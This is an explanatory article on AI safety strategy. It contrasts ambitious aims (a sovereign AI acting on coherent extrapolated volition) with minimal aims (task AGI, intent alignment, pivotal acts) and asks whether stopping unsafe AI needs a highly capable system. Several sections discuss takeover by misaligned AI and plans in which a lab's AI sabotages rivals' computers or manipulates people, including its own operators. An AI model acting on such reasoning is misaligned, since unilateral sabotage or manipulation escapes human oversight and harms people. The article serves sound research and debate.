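# Ambitious and minimal AI safety, and whether stopping unsafe AI takes a highly capable system

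## The problem of other people's AI

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including a global catastrophe. People in the field disagree about how much a safety plan should try to achieve. Some have the ambitious aim of building AI that shapes the long-run future according to human values, or an idealised version of them. Others have the minimal aim of avoiding catastrophe or completing one limited task, and leaving the rest of the future to people. An old argument in the field holds that the minimal aim may not be much easier, because avoiding catastrophe means dealing with every dangerous AI that anyone builds, and a system able to do that would itself have to be very powerful.

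Capability means what a system is able to do, whether or not anyone has it do those things. Researchers often summarize it as one number, as the research group Epoch AI does with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. But a single number hides how much a system's ability varies between tasks. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the best model scored 56% on MirrorCode, a test in which AI systems rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The same issue reported little sign that models learn from experience when they repeatedly play one complicated board game.

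*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is competitive with humans in every cognitive domain. Superintelligence is AI that far outdoes the best humans at practically all cognitive work.

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals that the people responsible for it want it to pursue. It may be misaligned because, for example, its training rewarded behaviour that only resembled what they wanted. A system's goals and capability can vary separately, and the danger depends on both. Unsafe AI here means a system that is capable enough to cause a global catastrophe, where neither its goals nor its operators reliably prevent one. This includes a very capable system that faithfully obeys a reckless owner, but not a chatbot that gives bad medical advice.

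### Why one safe system does not settle the matter

Anyone with a plan for AI safety has to address whether their own system is safe and what happens when somebody else builds an unsafe one.

Technical work on alignment mostly aims to make a developer's own AI safe. But a developer can succeed completely at this and be no closer to preventing harm from other people's AI. A carmaker that builds a safe car at least protects its own customers, whereas a laboratory that builds a safe AI doesn't protect even its own staff from a global catastrophe caused by a rival's system.

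Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers on the subject, illustrates this with a deck of cards in *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains alignment ideas. The deck has a few aces and many more non-aces. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for catastrophic. The other cards are all the lesser AIs, such as chess programs and stock-trading systems. The dealing continues until a black ace, a red ace or some other card that stops the deal turns up.

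A voice assistant is a non-ace, because its existence does nothing to stop somebody from developing general AI afterwards. This is true even if companies build voice assistants because, as one argument goes, consumers want those and not general AI.

An ordinary pack of 52 cards has two red aces and two black ones. If you deal from a shuffled pack, the first ace turns up at about the eleventh card on average, and the chance that it is black is 50%. If you shuffle in another 52 cards that aren't aces, the first ace turns up at the twenty-first card on average, but the chance that it is black is still 50%. Similarly, adding safe, weak systems to the world lengthens the wait without changing the odds. But if you add a joker that ends the deal, the chance that a black ace comes first drops from 50% to 40%.

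Arbital reserves the word "pivotal" for good events large enough to change the whole game. In the card analogy, a card that raised the share of red aces among those left in the deck from 10% to 90% would qualify, even though the dealing would continue. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be "highly desirable" but not pivotal, and a card that slowed the dealing by 1% would not be pivotal either. At the other extreme, the entry gives Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it as examples of systems that are perfectly safe but inconsequential.

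The card game makes at least two disputed assumptions. The first is that the cards do not affect one another, whereas a weak but safe AI might help researchers turn some of the remaining black aces red. Arbital replies that such help is usually one of many inputs and seldom shifts the odds by much. That is a claim about how research works, and it could be wrong for AI that does research itself. The second assumption is that there are no players who might agree to stop dealing.

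Most of the argument depends on whether a safe system can also stop others from building unsafe ones. A red ace ends the game because a good superintelligence could presumably keep a bad one from arising. But a laboratory that has built a safe system does not necessarily hold a red ace. If the system is too weak to affect what others do, and nobody finds a way to use its help effectively, the laboratory holds a red seven and the game continues.

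### A laboratory six months ahead

Suppose a laboratory has a safe system and is six months ahead of several rivals. Suppose also that it knows the system is safe, which is a generous assumption. In six months the rivals will have equally capable systems, and some will have carelessly skipped the precautions. The laboratory can use its lead in roughly five ways.

- It can use its system to reshape the world, so that the future follows human values and no rival is in a position to spoil it.
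- It can stop the rivals by force, for instance by sabotaging their computers, and otherwise leave the world as it is.
- It can put the system to work on safety research, in the hope that the rivals adopt the results and their systems come out safe as well.
- It can strengthen the world's defences, so that an unsafe system does no catastrophic damage when somebody builds one.
- It can seek an agreement, among companies or among governments, that nobody builds such systems until people know how to make them safe.

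Only the first of these requires the ambitious aim. The others serve the minimal one, and they seem to need very different amounts of capability. Sabotaging every rival against their resistance would probably take an extremely capable system, while people have negotiated treaties without any AI.

Six months is a fairly typical assumption in such plans. In *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and later joined the AI company Anthropic, imagined a company called Magma that could develop transformative AI within a year and had six months to two years to take special precautions. In *AI 2027*, a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain, competitors are three to nine months behind. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of rough working notes, gives a plan for a responsible company with a lead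 of one to twelve months.

Recent leads have been shorter. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but the next longest stay at the top, by OpenAI's o1, was a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that first place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. These figures are for models, so a stay also ends when a company overtakes its own best model, even though the company keeps its lead. Public rankings also leave out models that laboratories have not yet released. Six months still looks like a high estimate. If the real figure is closer to seven weeks, the slow options are affected most, and negotiation in particular would have to start well before anyone had a lead to use.

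A six-month lead also gives the laboratory a larger or smaller advantage in capability depending on how fast the whole field is moving. The example deliberately leaves open how capable the safe system is.

In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky argues that too many of those involved in developing AI want to race. He was working for one of the competitors at the time, which gave him a close view and perhaps also a stake. His claim contradicts a common account in which every developer wishes it could slow down but feels forced to race by the others, so that a credible deal would suit them all. If Karnofsky is right, an agreement has to bind people who would prefer not to have one, which is much harder than reassuring people who want one.

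The laboratory could give its safe design away, which works if using the design sacrifices little speed or performance. The roadmap's reasoning is that if the sacrifice is large, competitors who are racing hard will reject the design, and their systems will then very probably go rogue. Sharing is one of four ways in which, on that plan, the world might avoid a misaligned superintelligence. In the others, the leading company permanently outpaces its competitors, regulation stops them, or the company stops them itself through sabotage. Defence is not among the four. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* concedes that the plan's most likely outcome is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI, because a company with such a short lead can devote so little to safety.

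The laboratory could also give up its lead. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks*, which borrows the Magma example, considers three outcomes for the leading company. The company might automate AI development and safety work until its human researchers have nothing left to do, join a long coordinated pause (more than four months), or willingly let others overtake it. On its own, letting others overtake it leaves the second question entirely to them.

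The most detailed recent case for an agreement is *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the thinking behind it is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. In terms of the cards, this means dealing them more slowly, which by itself doesn't change the odds. The plan depends on what people do with the extra decade. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo, list solving alignment among its purposes.

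### From Friendly AI to a limited first system

The ambitious aim came first. *What is Friendly AI?* (May 2001) described a Friendly AI as one whose actions are on the whole beneficial to humans and humanity. A month later Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI*, gave the theory a book-length treatment for the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. The aim covered the whole future, and Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed an equally broad objective, roughly that the AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. By December 2017 the institute was asking much less of the first AGI. MIRI (2017) still wanted the best possible long-run future, but it held that people could say very little with confidence about what that was, and that anyone who rushed to lock in a version of it would probably make catastrophic mistakes. It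 therefore proposed two intermediate stages. The first would end the period in which AGI might cause an existential catastrophe, and the second would be a stable period in which people could work out what they wanted. For the first stage MIRI proposed an aligned AGI that would carry out a small set of science and engineering tasks, with no more capability than those tasks needed.

So MIRI still had the ambitious aim but had postponed it. The limited system it had in mind was still an AGI, because MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could end the danger.

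Does preventing unsafe AI everywhere, for long enough to matter, require a highly capable AI system, even if that system is used only for prevention? In 2017, MIRI said that it very probably does, though it allowed for other, less likely paths to a good outcome. Others think that narrow tools, large numbers of weaker systems, better defences or a treaty might be enough.

The word "minimal" can describe an aim or a level of capability, which are easy to confuse but need not go together. People might try to steer the whole long-run future slowly, through laws and institutions, with very little AI. Stopping every other developer on Earth is a modest aim in the sense that it leaves nearly everything about the future open, but it might still take more capability than any laboratory knows how to build safely.

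## AI meant to reshape the world by human values

A laboratory that uses its lead to reshape the world by human values has to decide which values to use. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, treats this as a separate problem from the engineering and distinguishes two views of it. The minimalist view is that people should tie AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoid unsafe outcomes, while the maximalist view is that they should align it with the correct or best scheme across a whole society or the whole world. Richard Ngo objects in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) that the maximalist definition lumps technical problems together with ethical and political ones.

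In its purest form, the ambitious aim calls for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), named a sovereign, an AI with an open-ended mandate to pursue broad, long-range goals in the world. Bostrom contrasted sovereigns with genies, which carry out one command and then wait for the next. A sovereign is meant to act without further commands, so a great deal depends on the goals it starts with.

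Yudkowsky thought it hopeless for the builders to write those goals down as a list. If human motivation were a sum of 245 components and programmers managed to transfer ten of them, he suggested, the AI would entirely disregard the other 235. It might, for instance, keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. A list also makes the opinions of whoever wrote it permanent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence and tell it to maximise glorious deaths in battle.

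The alternative is to specify the values indirectly, by giving the AI a procedure for working out what to value.

### What the AI would extrapolate

The best-known procedure of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). It starts from the difference between what people decide and what they want, or their volition. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he mistakenly thinks the diamond is in it. His volition is box B, where the diamond actually is.

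CEV extends this to all of humanity and to much harder questions. The AI would model people's minds and estimate what they would want after four changes:

- They know more.
- They think faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better.
- They are more like the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also hopes to become someone who hates nobody, the AI discounts the wish to kill.
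- They have grown up further together, because people change one another's minds.

The model wouldn't have to be exact. The AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition, and Yudkowsky thought this could be enough to act on.

He also gave three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is unpredictability in the result. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At short distance they would readily agree, at medium distance they would need long education and argument first, and at long distance they would find the result incomprehensible.

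The wishes of all living humans count, including those of small children and tribes who have never heard of AI. The AI acts only where their extrapolated wishes cohere. In Arbital's illustration, the AI prevents people from being turned into paperclips because nearly everyone would still want that however much they learned, but it doesn't intervene over pizza toppings because people would still disagree about them. If the wishes turn out too chaotic to extrapolate, the system should shut down safely.

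CEV has no settled rule for combining people's wishes. The 2004 essay initially weighs preferences by strength and clarity as well as number, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. It also requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. But partway through the essay, Yudkowsky made these rules optional, because they might make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first attempt. He wanted CEV only as a starting point, from which humanity's extrapolated will could write a different AI, a constitution or something else entirely.

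### Learning values instead of extrapolating them

Another indirect method, drawn from machine learning, is to have the AI infer values from human behaviour. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two extremes in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. An ambitious learner works out a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to keep pursuing them if the person dies, or even to rebuild the right kind of civilisation if humanity disappears. A narrow learner works out more immediate goals, for example that the person wants an appointment on Tuesday and doesn't want to inconvenience anyone.

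The ambitious version has to judge situations that nobody has ever faced. *What is narrow value learning?*, a post in Rohin Shah's sequence on value learning, explains that this is particularly hard because people haven't yet developed criteria for judging novel situations. The AI also has to allow for human error. A man who smokes every day may enjoy smoking, or he may want to stop and keep failing, and his purchases could look the same either way. To tell which is true, the AI needs a theory of which human actions are mistakes, and it can't get that theory from behaviour alone.

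Christiano accepted that only the ambitious version might solve the problem people ultimately care about, since a clever enough machine could make far better long-term plans than humans do. But he thought the narrow version would achieve more than it appears to. People have fairly clear intermediate goals, such as staying in control of their AI systems and better understanding what they want. An AI could use all its ingenuity to pursue those goals without needing a position on population ethics. It could also help people deliberate with fewer mistakes, and they could settle the long-term questions themselves.

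### The case for ambition

One argument for ambition is how much is at stake. Yudkowsky wrote of a future with trillions or even octillions of lives spread across galaxies, compared with the six billion people alive in 2004. If the first superintelligence largely determines how that future goes, a small improvement in its goals could matter more than almost anything else people do.

Survival doesn't guarantee a good future. Yudkowsky pointed to *With Folded Hands*, Jack Williamson's story in which robots protect people from all harm and leave them nothing worth doing. *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays by William MacAskill and his co-authors at the research organisation Forethought, makes the general argument. It multiplies the chance of survival by the value of the future if humanity survives. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 80% and that the survivors would achieve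 10% of the best feasible value. The expected value is 8% of the best feasible value. Making survival certain raises it to 10%, while doubling the quality of the surviving future raises it to 16%.

The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If survivors would reliably go on to build something close to the best future, survival is nearly all that matters. Survivors can also improve their world later, which favours securing survival first, unless early decisions about AI settle the later ones too. So the argument supports caring about more than survival, but it doesn't show that the first powerful AI should be a sovereign.

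A sovereign that acted on humanity's coherent wishes would also stop unsafe AI without a separate instruction to do so. Hardly anyone wants to die because of somebody else's AI, and few human wishes are more coherent than that. But this approach requires a superintelligence from the outset, aligned to the hardest target that anyone has proposed.

### Can anyone specify it?

In his Arbital essay, Christiano raises the concern that nobody knows how to define the ambitious target, even with unlimited computing power. A defender can reply that indirect specification makes the job much smaller, because the builders need only define a question, and they don't have to define it perfectly. Yudkowsky expected that a satisfactory first version could be used to ask for a better one.

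That works for some errors but not others. If the builders forget to mention friendship, a procedure that consults human minds will probably find it. But if the AI has a distorted idea of what it means for a person to want something, it will check its work using the same distorted idea. Arbital concedes that even "know more" and "extrapolate a human" are complicated, value-laden terms. It describes CEV as running on top of a system that does what its operators know they mean, which runs on top of a system that learns goals. For reasons like these, it recommends CEV for a project's second AI at the earliest, after a more limited system has removed the immediate danger.

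### Does extrapolation settle disagreement?

People's values differ, and some researchers deny that alignment should try to unify them. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replies to a critic that nobody he knows in the field believes there is one universal set of human values to put into the machine. Gabriel wants principles that treat people fairly and that most of them can support despite their different beliefs.

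Extrapolation is meant to handle such disagreement. Arbital gives the analogy of two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would accept an AI with the other's figure built in, and both would reject the average. But they could agree to build an AI that weighs the evidence properly, because they agree on how to answer the question. Similarly, people with opposed moral views might all accept a procedure that works out what each of them would think after learning and reflecting.

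The analogy is weaker than it looks, because an electron has a mass whatever scientists think. Suppose the world consists of 100 people who disagree about a moral question, whether factory farming should continue. At first 75 want it to continue because they like cheap meat, 5 want to end it, and 20 don't care. The AI then extrapolates what they would want if they knew what a pig experiences in a crate and what meat would cost if farmers produced it differently, and had heard one another's arguments. Suppose that 60 would then mildly want factory farming to continue, 10 would strongly want to end it, and 30 wouldn't care. Extrapolation has removed the disagreement about facts, and the remaining disagreement is about how much an animal's suffering matters.

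The AI's next step depends on how its designers told it to combine the answers. In the table, each supporter's preference is assumed to have a strength of 1.

| Rule | For factory farming | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 60 | 10 | It continues |
| Weighted by strength, each opponent caring 5 times as much as a supporter | 60 | 50 | It continues |
| Weighted by strength, each opponent caring 10 times as much | 60 | 100 | It ends |
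| One vote each, with 100 farm animals voting against | 60 | 110 | It ends |

Arbital argues that campaigners for animals do not need to seize control of the procedure, because few people would gain much from hurting animals once superintelligence exists, and a small minority with strong feelings should be enough to decide the outcome. In this example, the minority prevails only if each opponent cares more than six times as much as each supporter. Measuring that ratio from two people's brains requires a common scale, which the designers choose.

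They also choose when to stop extrapolating. Another century of imagined argument might win over the remaining 60, or it might convince the 10 that they had been sentimental. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who cares about hunting and becoming chief with a computer scientist who cares about an abstract question in a mathematical game. If people's concerns depend so much on their surroundings, the result will depend on the surroundings the AI imagines them growing up in. Yudkowsky's answer was that the AI should leave the options open where the outcome is unpredictable, but for the pigs that means factory farming continues.

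Arbital's version gives animals no vote of their own. It argues that including them could build in a mistake, and that people's extrapolated wishes will protect animals anyway if people would come to care about them on reflection. It also says that animals aren't sponsoring the project and can't get angry at being left out. Infants can't either, but Arbital includes them, partly because leaving them out would be unkind and partly because their relatives might take offence. An unsigned commenter on the page lists other schemes, such as weighting people by their current influence or counting everyone who has ever lived, and doubts that any of them is the obvious choice.

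Even a technical detail can determine the outcome. Arbital suggests combining people's wishes through a kind of parliament in which delegates bargain, which requires specifying what happens if the talks fail. In Bostrom's original proposal, one delegate chosen at random would then become dictator. Thomas Cederborg noticed a flaw in this. Suppose that 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Even if every other dictator would create heaven, the expected value of failed talks for the remaining 99% is about 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would be better off accepting a deal that gave them nothing, so the 1% could demand the entire future. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the point and wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, potentially including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV.

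The procedure's best defence is that humanity's extrapolated will can rewrite the rules, so none of these choices need be final. But the initial rules determine what that will is. Yudkowsky acknowledged that different reasonable starting points might lead to different stable end points, and he didn't much mind, as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live.

### Mistakes and permission

A sovereign that goes wrong may leave nobody able to correct it. As a safeguard, Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, one tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome before the irreversible step and answer only yes or no. If the answer was no, the programmers might try another version, up to about three in total. Choosing among three versions would give them log₂ 3, or roughly 1.6, bits of influence over the future.

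But the judge has to tell a catastrophe from moral progress, and both may look horrifying. Yudkowsky imagined Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Many would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and if they had held a veto, they would have blocked changes that most people now welcome. Without a judge, though, a hidden error would go uncaught. The check makes a disaster less likely but lets present prejudices limit the future, and that tradeoff seems worth making if the alternative is extinction.

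The builders also lack anyone's permission. Yudkowsky replied that they should give themselves no more say than anyone else. He asked what advice he would give to terrorists who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid ruining the future. He would tell them to include the whole world in the extrapolation, so he should do the same. This is a good answer to the charge of selfishness, but it doesn't amount to consent, because a few people would still be imposing the procedure on everyone, even if it is fair. Yudkowsky granted that handing the decision to humanity is itself a decision.

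Equality is also harder to defend if most people turn out to be selfish. He thought there was a real possibility that 80% of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, even after extrapolation. Arbital proposes a veto over everyone else's result, based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors, weighted by how much they contributed. If the result is vetoed, the AI extrapolates humanity's wishes again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power. The contributors then vote again, and a second veto shuts the system down. That might prevent an atrocity, but it gives the builders the special say that CEV was supposed to deny them.

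### Flourishing without a sovereign

Some recent work still gives AI a positive aim but doesn't put a single system in charge. In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that the field has concentrated on preventing harm, which they call negative alignment. The field has made real progress at this. The paper reports that models once refused almost no harmful requests and now refuse more than 97%. But a model can refuse every such request and still flatter its users or waste their time. Laukkonen and colleagues want AI that remains safe and also actively supports human and ecological flourishing.

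Laukkonen and colleagues take the danger of paternalism seriously. They want users and communities to decide for themselves what flourishing means, and anyone who just wants a system that follows instructions can have one. CEV, by contrast, lets a person's predicted future judgement overrule what they say now. Laukkonen and colleagues also want many legitimate centres of oversight, so that no one institution sets the values for everyone.

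The suggestion that positive aims would prevent some harms rests largely on an analogy with psychology, where cultivating strengths has reduced psychiatric symptoms. The analogy is not evidence about AI, and the proposal is still a research agenda. If it works, it could make the AI that people use every day much better for them. It would do little about a developer who ignored it and built something dangerous. A system with many centres of authority and no sovereign would still need another way to stop that developer.

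## Minimal aims, and the ways in which a plan can be minimal

A plan that doesn't try to reshape the world can still require a very capable AI. Curing one kind of cancer is a modest aim compared with running the future, but a system built to do it may need to know more biology than anyone alive. It needs hardly any moral philosophy, although it does have to understand that killing the patient doesn't count as a cure.

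At least five parts of a plan can be small or large, more or less independently:

- the task, which might be a single job or everything that people could ever want done
- the knowledge of human values that the AI needs to do the task acceptably
- the reliability that people demand, from near-certainty that nothing goes badly wrong down to a coin toss
- the capability that the AI must have
- the time for which the result must last

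When researchers call a proposal minimal or modest, they usually have only one or two of these in mind.

### Trying to do what the operator wants

*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, a definition now known as intent alignment. If the operator likes oranges and the AI buys her apples because it thinks she prefers them, the AI is still aligned, since it was trying to get her what she wants. Learning more would make it a better assistant but no more aligned. An aligned AI might also misread an instruction, overlook a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

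The definition of intent alignment requires only a little knowledge of values. It sets no level of capability, except that an AI too simple to recognise its operator can hardly be trying to do what she wants. Both an email assistant and a superintelligence could be intent-aligned. The definition also puts no condition on the operator, so an intent-aligned superintelligence can still be unsafe.

Christiano admitted that the definition was extremely imprecise. One difficulty is defining "trying" for a machine. An AI won't necessarily want whatever its training rewarded, just as most people don't set out to have as many children as possible, even though natural selection favored ancestors who reproduced.

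### An AI that finishes the job

Another way to ask for less is to limit the task. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a generally capable AI that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with a bounded amount of effort and resources. Such a system is usually called a task AGI, and is the same as what Bostrom calls a genie. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) gives the example of a system that can paint all cars pink without going on to fill the reachable universe with pink cars.

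Suppose the AI scores its plans by the probability that one particular car is pink. A coat of paint might give 99%. A second coat and a locked garage might give 99.9%, and an army around the garage 99.99%. More effort always raises the score. If the goal is only a probability of at least 95%, the first coat is enough and the army adds nothing. But the army still satisfies the goal, so the AI also needs some reason to prefer the smaller plan. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* adds that a bounded goal doesn't help much if some process inside the AI is unbounded, such as one that tries to improve memory efficiency as far as possible.

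A task AGI has several advantages over a sovereign, which Arbital suggests might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". A task AGI can ask its users questions before and during the work. It needs only as much power as the job requires, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Explaining what counts as safely curing cancer is difficult, but it may be easier than explaining everything people value.

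In comments on the same page, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how much the AI should predict people's wishes instead of asking. Christiano thought a genie that always had to ask would soon become impractical, because people would need AI help to make their decisions, and those AIs would have to ask people in turn. He proposed a version that asks only occasionally and otherwise predicts the answer. He argued that if its predictions were accurate, it would fail catastrophically only where the original genie would have failed too. He also expected most wrong predictions to be harmless, because predicting that people won't order their own deaths takes no subtle understanding of human values.

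Yudkowsky replied that a powerful search for plans people would approve might find one that they would approve by mistake and that would kill them, even though the AI had predicted their approval correctly. He preferred a system that could safely make a burrito without being able to predict what people would think about the long-run effects of AI burrito-making on society.

He thought it more likely than not that a sovereign would be much harder to build than a cautious genie. But he also thought it possible that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything specific at all, and that a sovereign is only 1% harder. In that case, reducing the AI's need to understand human values would make it hardly any easier to build.

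### How safe is safe enough?

Yudkowsky later lowered the bar for reliability to near the minimum. He wrote in 2022 that he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A pivotal act is a feat of engineering big enough to greatly change the world's situation, and his usual example is one that stops everyone else from building unsafe AI. Nate Soares, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, was happy to call an AGI "safe" by the same standard in *A central AI alignment problem*. He also thought it silly to seek provable guarantees of safety.

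Taken literally, the standard would be met by a system with a 49% chance of killing everyone, or by one that was certain to kill 900 million people. But Yudkowsky was making a claim about difficulty. He expected that any developer who could do better than near-certain extinction could probably get the risk below 5% with only slightly more effort. This is a guess, and engineers often find that each further reduction in the failure rate takes more work than the one before. If he is wrong, a plan that aims only for his standard could leave a risk that hardly anyone would knowingly accept.

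The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) asks for more than survival and much less than perfection. In the first essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he counts the problem as solved once people have done four things:

- avoided a loss of control, in which AIs that have gone rogue become the dominant actors on the planet
- gained access to the main benefits of superintelligence
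- built superintelligent agents
- become able to draw out those agents' main beneficial abilities safely

People could also avoid the problem by never building such agents, or handle it by building them and safely using them only for limited purposes, such as mathematics. Carlsmith does not consider either a failure.

Carlsmith's definition leaves out several stricter standards. The AI needn't fully share the values that people would hold after ideal reflection, as a sovereign acting on coherent extrapolated volition would need to. The developers needn't know how to make every more powerful system safe, or how to keep pace with extremely careless competitors. They don't even have to prevent a loss of control during the next few decades. He acknowledges that by the time somebody solves the problem in his sense, another developer's rogue AI may already be loose, and it may be too late to stop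 it. He hopes that help from safe, superintelligent AI would make the remaining problems easier, including the problem of other people's AI.

In 2022, Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, proposed a smaller first step, an AI aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable AI. He called this a minimal viable product for alignment, after the minimum viable product that software companies often begin with, which is the simplest version that is of any use. The AI needn't be smarter than the best human experts, interact with the physical world or the open internet, or reveal everything it knows.

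| Proposal | Task | Knowledge of values | Reliability | Capability | How long the result must last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | Whatever the operator wants | Enough to try to find out what the operator wants | The right motive, with room for mistakes | No set level | No set time |
| Task AGI | A series of bounded jobs | What counts as doing each job safely | No set figure, but users can check the work | General, but no more than the jobs need | Until each job is done |
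| Yudkowsky's survival bar | One pivotal act | Very little beyond not killing people | Under a 50% chance of killing over a billion | Enough for the pivotal act, which he thinks is a great deal | Long enough to keep others from destroying the world |
| Carlsmith's definition | Most of what superintelligence could usefully do | Enough for safe and useful help, without fully shared values | No loss of control so far | At least minimal superintelligence | Until one developer has safe access |
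| Leike's minimal viable product | Research on alignment | Enough to be useful to researchers, who judge its ideas | "Sufficiently aligned" | No greater than the best human experts | Until it helps to align a more capable system |

The survival bar requires the least reliability of the five, but one of the highest levels of capability. Leike's proposal needs much less capability because it leaves most of the work for later. Its first product is research, which somebody still has to use before a less careful developer builds something dangerous. Task AGI falls anywhere between the two, depending on the task.

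### The least dangerous thinking

The minimality principle is a rule for choosing among plans for the first AGI. It is based on the idea that, when the first AGI is built, making an AI slightly more powerful also makes it slightly more dangerous. The AGI should therefore carry out the least dangerous plan that will prevent the next AGIs from destroying the world, perhaps six months later. The principle is unusual in basing this choice mainly on the thinking a plan requires from the AI, so the plan with the fewest drastic physical actions may not be the safest.

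Suppose an AI could stop a rival project in two ways. It could persuade the rival's managers, engineers and investors to close the project, which would break nothing and hurt nobody. But it would have to understand dozens of people well enough to change their minds, and it could use the same skill on its own operators. Alternatively, it could design a machine to wreck the rival's computers. That would almost certainly be illegal, but it could well be the better plan under the minimality principle, because the AI might only have to think about metal and electricity.

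The behaviorist genie, a kind of task AGI listed on Arbital, fits this reasoning. Its designers would let it model human minds only in a very limited way, but would let it understand the material world well enough to invent nanotechnology (engineering on the scale of molecules).

The same rule applies inside the AI. Searching for a strategy across every field is probably more dangerous than searching within one, because the resulting strategy could involve hacking, biology or manipulating people. The designers might therefore restrict most searches to one field. When the AI needed a wider search, it would have to get permission first, and its operators would check the result before using it.

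The principle is hard to apply because nobody can measure how dangerous an AI's thinking is, and an AI that has to get past security guards needs some understanding of what guards do. The comparison also leaves out much that matters to other people, such as whether wrecking a rival's computers would start a war. If people can persuade the rival without the AI's help, the AI doesn't need to do any dangerous thinking, so the principle favors giving people as much of the plan as they can manage.

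### Two strawberries

Yudkowsky's best-known example of a small task that needs a powerful AI is to put two strawberries on a plate, identical at the cellular level but not necessarily the molecular level, and then do nothing else. Soares explains what each part is meant to test. Copying a strawberry cell by cell requires a very capable AI. If the AI makes strawberries and not something else, its builders have shown that they can direct it. If it then stops, they have shown either that it is corrigible, meaning roughly that it accepts limits and correction, or that it has an excellent grasp of what people mean by doing nothing.

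To make two strawberries with matching cells, an AI would have to record how a whole fruit is put together and then build it again, which would probably require inventing several new technologies. Yet its users would have to tell it almost nothing about justice, happiness or a good life. Writing a kind letter to a widow is almost the opposite, since it takes a good understanding of what people care about but no new technology.

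The instruction to do nothing else still depends on human values. The AI can't follow it literally, because it has to get its atoms from somewhere, and building the equipment will use energy and make waste. People mean that it should do nothing else harmful, or nothing else that matters, and the AI has to know roughly what that covers. One suggestion is to put all the materials in a room, or a football stadium if necessary, and require the AI to do the job without directly affecting much outside. That reduces the problem, but the AI must still care about the boundary when crossing it would make the job easier.

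Critics also doubt that the strawberry task is a good test of the alignment people need. More than 150,000 people die every day, so an AI that truly cared about human life might fail the test by refusing to spend its time copying a strawberry and then sitting idle. They also find it hard to imagine training a very intelligent system to want exactly one strawberry copied and then to want nothing more. Defenders reply that the pivotal acts they consider most promising pose a similarly hard problem of the same kind.

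That reply depends on what the pivotal act is. The strawberry task is a fair test if the act involves building unfamiliar technology and then stopping. But if it involves years of cooperation with governments, an AI that cares about people may be more useful than one that can stop on command.

### Safety first, the long run later

Soares thinks that figuring out how to aim an AGI at anything is harder than deciding where to aim it. Even so, he recommends aiming the first AGI at simple, limited goals that would end the period of acute risk. He thinks its builders should then hand the future over to some process that can reliably aim minds at what is good. MIRI proposed a two-stage plan in the same order in 2017.

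The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill call the second stage the long reflection. Humanity would then be safe from catastrophe and could debate what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. People could therefore work to prevent extinction without first settling questions such as the moral status of farm animals.

But the first stage has to last for as long as the reflection takes. Suppose that whatever ended the danger has a 1% chance of failing each year. It then has about a 95% chance of lasting five years, but only about a 37% chance of lasting a century. To get a 90% chance of lasting a century, people would have to reduce the yearly risk to about 0.1%. A quick act of sabotage might be enough for five years, but lasting a century probably requires institutions or machines that keep working long after the original developers have gone.

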